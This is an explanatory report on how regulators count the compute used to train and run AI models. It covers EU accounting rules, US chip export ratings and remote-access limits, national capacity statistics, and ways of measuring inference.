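The study's framework is narrower than the Commission's rule, mainly in its treatment of private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate such data if other developers could reuse it, partly because the computation per sample varies so much. A developer that generates a hundred answers and keeps the best may end up with much the same training example as one that generates ten, but use ten times the computation. Erben and colleagues also worry about treating a company that generates data differently from one that buys it.

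The Commission's rule handles both points reasonably well. It counts everything generated, so nobody has to work out how much computation each sample took, and it distinguishes public from private data rather than data a developer made from data it bought. The rule also fits the law better because, as the study acknowledges, recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

| Activity | Commission's broad total | Erben and colleagues |
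|---|---|---|
| Reusable private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count |
| Running a teacher to correct a student during training | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Training the teacher | Does not count | Does not count if the teacher is fixed |
| Training an auxiliary model | Does not count | Counts if the two models train each other |
| Starting from several models' weights | Add the compute of all of them | Use the largest one |
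| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

For auxiliary models, by contrast, the study counts more computation than the Commission does. The study includes the training of a second model if the two models depend on each other, as in generative adversarial networks, where one model produces images and the other learns to detect fakes. The Commission excludes auxiliary models without this exception. A value function that learns alongside the main model would probably count under the study's test, but the Commission explicitly excludes it.

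The two also differ on how to count combined models. For models merged by averaging their weights, the study counts any shared training once and adds the training unique to each. If two specialist models were trained from the same base model, which took 6 × 10^24 operations, and each took another 1.5 × 10^24, the merged model's total is 9 × 10^24. Adding the two specialists' full totals would give 1.5 × 10^25, because it would count the base model's training twice.

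If a developer instead combines several existing models to start a mixture-of-experts model, the study recommends counting only the largest one's compute, because the combination mostly draws on abilities the models already had. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 operations each would then give a starting figure of 9 × 10^24, below the limit, whereas the Commission's rule would give 9 × 10^25, nine times the limit. The study acknowledges that a developer could use its approach to hide operations, though it says there is no known evidence that anyone would gain from doing so. The Commission's rule is safer, but it overstates what some combined models can do.

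### When another company modifies the model

Many companies take a finished model and train it further for their own purposes. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations.

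The Commission made the test relative because the same modification takes more operations on a larger model. A fixed threshold would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

A modifier may not know the original figure and may have no way to estimate it. In that case the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the mark is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
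- If it is any other general-purpose model, the mark is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These fallback values are usually much stricter than the actual thresholds. A third of the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25, nearly four times the fallback. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the systemic-risk limit, the actual threshold is 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback for models below that limit. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to find out or estimate how much computation the original model's training used.

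The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third test at present. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after the pre-training stage. That is a quarter of the pre-training compute, so if another company had done this later training, it would have stayed below one third.

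The rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk limit. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a second company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. If the first company had done all the training, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 and the model would be over the limit. But the second company added only 31 per cent of the original computation, so it does not become a provider under the indicative test, and the first company's model still counts as 8 × 10^24 operations.

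Much therefore depends on who modified the model, which is not always obvious. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Designs that comply on paper

Developers can learn from any precise rule which computation doesn't count. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition creates incentives for designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". The regulator then has to revise the definition, and developers adapt again. A developer near the limit could already use the Commission's exclusions by publishing its synthetic data, learning from another company's much larger model, or starting with someone else's model and staying below the one-third threshold.

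Some of these methods work well enough that developers may be tempted to use them. In a 2023 experiment that the study cites, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on synthetic mathematics problems. Its score on a standard test of school-level word problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent, and the fine-tuning used about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training. The gain was in one narrow skill, but it suggests how much a model can learn when most of the compute is used to generate the data rather than to train on it.

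The proposal relies on a broad presumption instead of a rule for every technique. New methods would count unless they met an exclusion, so developers would gain less by inventing methods that no rule mentions. The regulator could also require developers to count the computation used by any technique it considered risky, however small the amount. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its total is below 10^25 floating-point operations.

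The presumption handles new techniques well, and the Commission's general rule works similarly. The presumption does not address the explicit exclusions, the largest of which is distillation. The Commission could designate a powerful student model, but it would first have to learn that the model was powerful, and a provider whose total is below the limit has no duty to notify the Commission on the basis of that total.

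Broad rules also burden developers acting in good faith. Some plan their models years ahead, and a training run that started below the limit could finish above it because the regulator changed its position on whether a technique counts. Counting too much can also discourage useful methods. For example, merging two models may double the reported compute without doubling the merged model's capabilities, and a developer near the limit might avoid merging just to stay under it.

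## Rating chips, clusters and national computing capacity

Officials who license chip exports or plan a country's computing capacity measure hardware rather than models. The US government has an exact formula for rating a single chip, but figures for whole countries are much rougher.

### Total processing performance

The US export-control list has an entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090, that sets out how to rate them. Its text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The formula for total processing performance is:

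TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their ratings.

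Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is practically the same.

BIS includes bit length in the TPP because chips work faster on shorter numbers. It gives two ways to reach a TPP of 4,800: 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. A limit of 600 trillion operations per second at any bit length would miss the 16-bit chip, even though the two chips are about equally powerful. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest rating applies.

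Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a chip maker can't lower a chip's rating by switching to integers. Exporters must also use the chip's speed on dense tables of numbers. Many AI chips run faster on sparse tables, in which a fixed share of the entries are zero, and makers often advertise that higher speed. For the H100 at 16 bits, the advertised sparse figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as the dense 8-bit figure. Multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct rating.

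TPP is a theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest speed the manufacturer claims. It takes no account of utilisation.

### Performance density

If BIS limited only TPP, a designer could divide a large processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and the buyer could connect them again. BIS therefore also calculates the chip's performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

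A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in nearly all advanced processors. Nvidia gives the H100's die area as 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is its TPP of 15,824 divided by 814, or about 19.4. A chip with a quarter of the H100's die area and a quarter of its TPP, or 3,956, would have the same density, far above the strictest limit of 5.92.

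A designer can lower the density by making the die larger, but this is expensive. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 needs a die of about 811 square millimetres to keep its density under 5.92. Such a die is almost as large as the H100's, and close to the largest that standard chip-making machines can print in one exposure.

BIS introduced this test after its first rule, issued in October 2022, failed. That rule combined processing speed with interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. In October 2023 BIS stopped using interconnect bandwidth to identify restricted chips, the National Law Review reported. Wiley Rein's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* described the new rule as simpler, broader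 and partly a response to circumvention.

### Which chips need a licence

Entry 3A090 has two levels for processors. A chip belongs to a level if it meets both conditions in any one row.

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

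Neither level covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. This leaves out most gaming cards. Faster gaming cards are on the list but may qualify for a licence exception.

Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the destination. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including a group under a US arms embargo that contains China. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips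 in overseas data centres*, 2026).

When limits are precise, chip designers know exactly what they can sell. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market to perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368 and, on a die the size of the H100's, a density of 2.9, just under the lower level's limits of 2,400 and 3.2. But the H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. When a language model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time reading the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic, so the H20 was far better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, even though it was below both limits.

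### The January 2026 limits for China

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a limit on memory bandwidth as part of a rule that made some chip sales to China easier. Until then, it had reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications case by case for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

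BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above those figures. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

Memory bandwidth includes all traffic between the processor and its working memory, whether or not the memory is in the same package. If the processor reaches some memory over its links to other devices, the exporter may count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must include it in one of the two figures.

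For these sales, BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to review each shipment, rather than relying on the data sheet alone. The laboratory may do this by testing a sample it selects. It checks the TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and amount of memory in the package against the application. The laboratory cannot have a financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell a faster version under an old name.

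BIS also uses TPP to limit export quantities. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers had received a million H200s, the limit for China and Macau would be 500,000 chips, or about 7.9 billion TPP. The limit applies to each product separately, so it does not cap China's total imports.

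To get a licence for a chip that meets all these conditions, applicants must also show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, that the buyer has adequate security, and that no military user will get remote access.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries still face a presumption of denial. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exports to these sites have required a licence since November 2023. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, even though the policy is meant to limit computing power in China.

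### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The interim final rule of November 2026 narrows that exemption. It aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipments, according to the BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

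Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer listed chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means the chips' combined TPP is more than 12 million.

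Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. Either set of chips would have a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A Chinese developer that stayed below the limit could still fine-tune models or run them for customers, but could hardly train a frontier model from scratch.

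An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because linked data centres count as one. Data centres are linked if a network lets them work as a single unit, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for European customers may need a licence before renting them to Chinese customers.

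It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describe the limit as applying to computing power for "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley Rein describe it as applying to "an entity". If an operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, the combined 12.7 million TPP is above the limit on the first reading, but on the second, each company's 6.3 million is below it. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider keeping computing for these customers separate from the rest, which suggests they expect BIS to add the customers together. They also list how to add up computing power as a key issue for public comments, which close on 19 January 2027.

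A second difficulty is that TPP measures speed rather than total computation. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first customer can perform about 46 times as many operations. BIS could add a limit on chip-hours, but operators would then have to record and report how long each customer used the chips.

Operators that provided more than this amount before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Stan reports that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. These systems can use large numbers of AI chips, so BIS will have to find out what customers run on the chips as well as how many they rent.

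The same rule tightens the controls on chip factories, which often make processors to another company's design without knowing how fast they will be. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. One way to do so is to have an approved designer provide the TPP. Otherwise, BIS has let factories and approved packaging companies use the number of transistors, which they can estimate by multiplying the die area by the maximum number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre. The presumption does not apply to chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule narrows these options for chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised.

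### Reporting large clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, but only about 50,500 with 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify a bit length, so a company with 70,000 H100s could argue that it was above or below the limit. A limit stated in TPP would have avoided the problem. At 16 bits, 10^20 operations per second is 1.6 billion TPP, about 133 times the limit in the November 2026 rule. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

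The order's other weakness was that it covered each data centre separately. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would not have had to report either site on the 16-bit count, even if it used both for one training run. The newer rule on linked data centres handles this better.

Some companies now have far more chips than the order was written for. SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 AI chips in 2026, bringing its total to nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). If each chip were only as fast as an H100, their combined 16-bit speed would be about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 14 times the order's limit. A company's total does not show how many chips can work on the same model, which depends on where they are and how the company has connected them.

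### What LINPACK and MLPerf measure

TPP and the cluster limit both use theoretical speeds, whereas benchmarks measure how fast a machine completes an actual task. The best-known benchmark is LINPACK, which the TOP500 project uses to rank the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year.

In the Linpack test, a machine solves a very large set of linear equations with as many unknowns as equations. Solving n equations takes about (2/3) × n³ operations, and the score is the number of operations divided by the time in seconds. A set of 10 million equations takes about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, so a machine that solves it in 1,000 seconds scores 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the November 2025 TOP500 list with about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

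LINPACK requires 64-bit precision, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers do not. An H100 performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The ratio varies between chips, and designers of some newer AI chips have sacrificed much of the 64-bit speed to make room for lower-precision formats, so a machine's TOP500 rank is a poor guide to how well it trains models. A related test, HPL-MxP, allows lower precision and suits AI hardware better. Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and most AI companies do not submit their clusters. China's supercomputing centres have also largely stopped entering their newest machines.

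MLPerf, a family of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to what AI developers do. The training tests measure how long each participant takes to train a specified model to a specified quality. The inference tests mainly measure how many requests a trained model handles per second. Because participants run a complete job, the results reflect the network and software as well as the chips.

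A good MLPerf result is a poor guide to the size of a real training run. In 2025, Nvidia completed the Llama 3.1 405B training test in about ten minutes with more than 5,000 of its Blackwell chips, or roughly 850 GPU-hours. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours to train the model itself, though on slower chips.

Neither LINPACK nor MLPerf gives the total compute used to train a model, because neither measures how long the owner spent training it. A cluster that trained one model for six months would get the same scores as an identical cluster that stood idle. MLPerf training results can still help outsiders estimate the total, because they give some idea of the utilisation a well-run cluster can achieve.

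### The OECD's count of cloud regions

There is no international register of AI chips, so the OECD starts with the lists of cloud regions that public cloud providers publish. These providers rent out computers over the internet, and their cloud regions are the places where they operate data centres. *The geography of AI compute* describes the method that the OECD developed with researchers from Oxford University Innovation to map the AI hardware in these regions.

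Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. They select the providers with a significant share of the world market, identify their cloud regions from public information, and record which regions offer hardware suited to AI. They then count the regions in each country and categorise countries by what is available there. The OECD's data page, *AI compute*, lists the chips involved, from Nvidia's recent B300 and Google's TPUs to cards from about a decade ago.

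The main finding from 2025 is that the United States and China together have nearly half of all AI-equipped cloud regions, according to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*. Their share of computing power could be quite different, because a region with 500 H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. This is the method's largest source of error, and the researchers can't easily correct it because cloud providers rarely publish the number of chips at each site.

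The count also leaves out clusters that companies or governments build for themselves, including some of the largest in the world, and it is incomplete even within the public cloud. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a related study by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, covers nine providers that together have about 70 per cent of the world market.

Unlike a count of chips, that study distinguishes where computing power is located from the nationality of the companies that own the data centres and of those that supply the chips. A country may have several well-equipped cloud regions, all owned by American companies and using American chips. Local universities could rent computing time there, but the government would have little control over the supply. For a ministry planning national capacity, the OECD's count is most useful as a list of places where some AI hardware is available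 to rent.

The United States briefly planned to measure countries' chip imports in TPP. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP over a set period, which they could have doubled through an agreement with the US government. The firm equates the quota to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and dividing 790 million by the H100's TPP gives 49,900. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The quotas would have produced consistent figures for new imports, but not for chips a country already had or bought from suppliers outside US control.

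### China's capacity statistics

China publishes an official total for its computing power in EFLOPS, or 10^18 floating-point operations per second. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent" computing power, the part suited to AI, at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. That is the combined peak 16-bit speed of about 800,000 H100s.

The number format makes these statistics easy to misread. The National Data Administration had reported 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power for the end of 2024, and the figure for six months later was almost nine times as high. The two figures can't be compared directly to measure growth, because the older one was for 32-bit numbers and the newer one for 16-bit numbers, which many AI chips process several times faster. Anyone comparing Chinese figures from different years, or with another country's, has to check the format first.

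The official total is also a sum of rated speeds, so it includes chips that nobody is using. Chinese local governments and companies built many data centres quickly after 2022, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that much of this new capacity stood unused. Chips from different makers may also be hard to combine for a single training run, even though the total adds their speeds together. The total is probably a reasonable guide to how much hardware China has installed, but a weak guide to how large a model a Chinese company could train.

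### Electricity as a substitute

When the number of chips is unknown, analysts sometimes measure electricity use instead. Data centres cannot run without electricity, power companies meter it, and large connections need permits. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It attributed 45 per cent of the data centres' use to the United States, 25 per cent to China and 15 per cent to Europe.

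To estimate computing operations from electricity use, an analyst has to assume which chips the data centre contains. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and can perform about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The older A100 uses up to 400 watts and can perform about 0.8 trillion. The same amount of electricity could therefore correspond to nearly twice as much computing in a country with newer chips. American export controls probably make these estimates less accurate for China, because they force its companies to use less efficient hardware.

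The national figures also cover all data centres, including those that store photographs, stream films or process bank payments, which is the largest source of error when the figures are used to measure AI. Cooling and other equipment add to the electricity used, and how much they add depends on the building and the climate.

Electricity is a better measure of computing capacity at a single site, but it can still mislead. Morales reports that SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its chips fully online. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so an analyst who knew only about the plant would estimate at most 860,000 chips of that type. The company plans to have nearly 1.44 million chips, and its newer ones use more power than an H100. The plant alone could not run them all, so the analyst would also need to know how much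 power the company gets from elsewhere.

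## Measuring the computation used to run models

A chip count or an electricity bill covers both training and inference, the running of finished models. Officials who want to know how much computation inference uses have to measure it separately, which is harder than measuring training because deployment has no fixed end, often has no single operator, and grows with the number of customers. So far, governments have asked companies for very little information about inference.

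### Two operations per parameter per token

The usual approximation for a language model is:

C ≈ 2 × P × T

P is the number of parameters active for each token, and T is the total number of tokens the model reads and writes. The multiplier is 2 instead of the training formula's 6 because running a finished model doesn't require the backward pass.

A model with 200 billion active parameters performs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. If it handles a trillion tokens a day, it performs about 4 × 10^23 operations a day. In 25 days, it performs 10^25 operations, which is the EU's systemic-risk threshold for training.

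Analysts can convert such a figure into estimates of hardware and electricity use. The digital4better method for estimating AI's environmental footprint calculates operations from a model's active parameters and token count, then adjusts for utilisation to estimate chip-hours and energy. At 20 per cent utilisation, the model in the example would need about 23,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, they would draw about 33 megawatts. At 40 per cent utilisation, both the number of chips and the power draw would halve.

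The formula underestimates the computation for very long texts because, like the training formula, it leaves out attention. It can also greatly overestimate it because providers cache (store and reuse) intermediate results for text that the model has already read. Suppose an AI agent takes 50 steps, adds 2,000 tokens at each step, and rereads all the text so far each time. It reads 2.55 million tokens in total, but only 100,000 of them are new. With a perfect cache, the model performs the two operations per parameter only for the new tokens. A regulator who applied the formula to the full token count would get a figure about 25 times too high.

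### Why deployment is harder to count

One company usually plans, pays for and completes a training run. Once the model is ready, the developer and cloud companies may both serve it to customers, and if the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can run it without telling the developer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that training also works best in a single data centre, whereas a company can easily spread inference over many sites. A developer also can't plan the total amount of inference in advance, because it depends on how popular the model becomes.

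Some companies and governments publish token counts, but these are hard to interpret. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in October 2026 that the company's model services process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. That is about 1.8 × 10^24 operations a day if the average model has 20 billion active parameters, and ten times as many if it has 200 billion. *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that much of the traffic comes from Google's search engine and office software rather than from outside customers, but gives no breakdown.

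China's national figures are even harder to reconcile. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that total for March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. Premier Li Qiang said that daily use of Chinese models had passed 100 trillion tokens by the end of May, according to Xinhua's *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion for June. Either use more than tripled in three months or the counts cover different things. For example, use of Chinese models includes use by foreign customers, which a count of use within China would leave out.

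The June figure also shows why estimating computation from a token count requires knowing the model's size. Processing 500 trillion tokens a day with a model that has 200 billion active parameters would take 2 × 10^26 operations a day. That is about three times as many as all the AI chips counted in China's official total for June 2025 could have performed at full speed. China has added chips since then, but most of the tokens were probably processed by much smaller models or came from a cache.

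### Per answer, per task and in total

A regulator might want to know how much computation a model uses for one answer, for one user or task, or across all its copies. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, the figures could look like this:

| Quantity | Example | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 500 tokens | 2 × 10^14 |
| One answer with long reasoning | 100,000 tokens | 4 × 10^16 |
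| One agent task, without a cache | 2.55 million tokens | 1 × 10^18 |
| All copies for a day | 1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^23 |

Computation per answer is the measure most closely related to capability, because a model can often solve harder problems when it reasons for longer. It is a poor indicator of harm, since a model can write a convincing fraudulent email in 300 tokens but may use millions attempting a mathematical proof.

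Computation per user or task is more informative about agents than computation per call, because an agent may make hundreds of calls that each use little computation to finish one job. A sudden rise in one customer's use could come from an automated hacking campaign or from a company translating its archives. A customer can also hide a large job by dividing it among several accounts.

The total computation used across all copies of a model indicates how widely people use it and how much electricity running it uses. This total is closer to the number of users, which EU law already lets the Commission consider, than to a measure of capability. A small model that sorts email for a billion people could have a higher total than the most capable model.

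These quantities also differ too much in size for one threshold to cover them all. Anthropic lets some customers send up to 10 million tokens a minute. If the model had 200 billion active parameters, a customer sending tokens at that rate continuously, without a cache, would need nearly five years to reach 10^25 operations.

### How longer reasoning improves answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token requires another pass through the parameters, and the model can use what it has already written to check a result or try another approach. The parameters stay the same, so the model's training compute doesn't change.

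Software can also run the model many times on the same problem and choose the best attempt. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The correct attempt still has to be identified, so the method works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

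Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much computation at run time improves performance about as much as five times as much pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual computation per answer would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which is above every threshold in the EU and the United States. The rule is based on research from 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models were on sale, and Ord warns that many techniques stop helping after a certain point. But that point has been rising. In OpenAI's demonstration, its o3 model used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

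One model can therefore have several levels of capability. Google lets customers of its Gemini 3 models choose among four levels of thinking, and the training compute is the same for all four. A regulator who knows only the training compute can't tell which level a customer is using.

Longer reasoning also limits how many people can use a model at its best. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can produce only 1 per cent as many answers.

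### Where training and use overlap

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference, because a model has to produce answers before software can score them. Suppose a developer has a model with 200 billion active parameters attempt each of a million problems 64 times, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. Producing these 640 billion tokens takes about 2.6 × 10^23 operations. If the developer then trains the model on one attempt in eight, that takes another 1 × 10^23 operations, so inference accounts for nearly three quarters of the computation in the training run.

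Generating answers for training looks much the same on the chips as generating them for customers, and a company can use the same machines for both. Only the company's records show which answers went to customers and which went into training.

Legally, the purpose of computation matters more than the type of arithmetic. Erben and colleagues don't count customers' inference toward a developer's training threshold, but they count the same techniques when the developer uses them in training. The European Commission similarly counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data.

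A harder case is a company that answers paying customers' questions and later trains its next model on those answers. The Commission's general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which suggests that the computation used to generate the answers counts. The company could argue otherwise under recital 111, which covers activities intended to improve a model before deployment, because it generated the answers for customers. Companies now process so many tokens that including this computation could move a model across the threshold.

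### What the law requires now

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern models in use, finds that existing rules based on training compute impose no duties related to inference. The review covers the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code. The finding also holds for newer laws in California, New York and South Korea, which the review does not cover. All three set their thresholds by the number of operations used in training, and none requires a company to report how much computation its customers use.

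The finding holds for the EU's thresholds but not for all of its rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a form with an entry for inference. The provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and records the hardware used and the number of operations required, to two significant figures. For that example, the simple formula gives 4 × 10^16 operations for a model with 200 billion active parameters.

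This entry concerns energy consumption, which the Act requires providers to document for their models. The energy used in inference also depends on the hardware and the data centre, so the form covers only the part that depends on the model. It doesn't cover how many tokens customers use. Providers give the figure to the AI Office or national authorities only on request, and officials must keep it confidential.

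The US export rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips comes closest to limiting inference, since it applies whether a Chinese customer uses the chips to train a model or to run one. But it limits the speed of the chips, not the total computation.

### Thresholds and other options

The simplest proposal is to add inference compute to the training total. Ord objects that a training threshold identifies a model that could be dangerous, while a combined threshold would depend on how someone used the model. The same model could be above the limit for a customer who paid for long reasoning and below it for everyone else.

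Ord instead suggests a two-level threshold. It would cover every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. A developer could apply this test before release, without measuring how much people use the model. Most leading models are now trained for long reasoning, however, so the rule would in practice lower the threshold to 10^24 and cover many more developers.

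Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. The ratings rely on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already use the technology | 15 | Counting tokens per request, identifying customers, limiting their rate of use, suspending access |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Recording which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle a request; running models in secure hardware that can prove which model it ran |
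| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used for each answer |

Companies built the tools behind the 15 "ready" options for billing, security and preventing abuse, and a regulator would still need common definitions and a way to check the figures. A second person rated seven of the 20 options and agreed with Ansari on five, so some of the ratings could reasonably be a step lower.

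Most of the options also depend on an honest operator. Ansari judges 13 of the 20 adequate against unskilled users who try to misuse a model, but only three against the most capable users. Ansari rates none adequate and 17 inadequate against a state that runs models on its own machines, because it can switch off the counters and filters. These tools could help a government supervise commercial services, but not a hostile government's data centres.

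### Whether governments should measure inference

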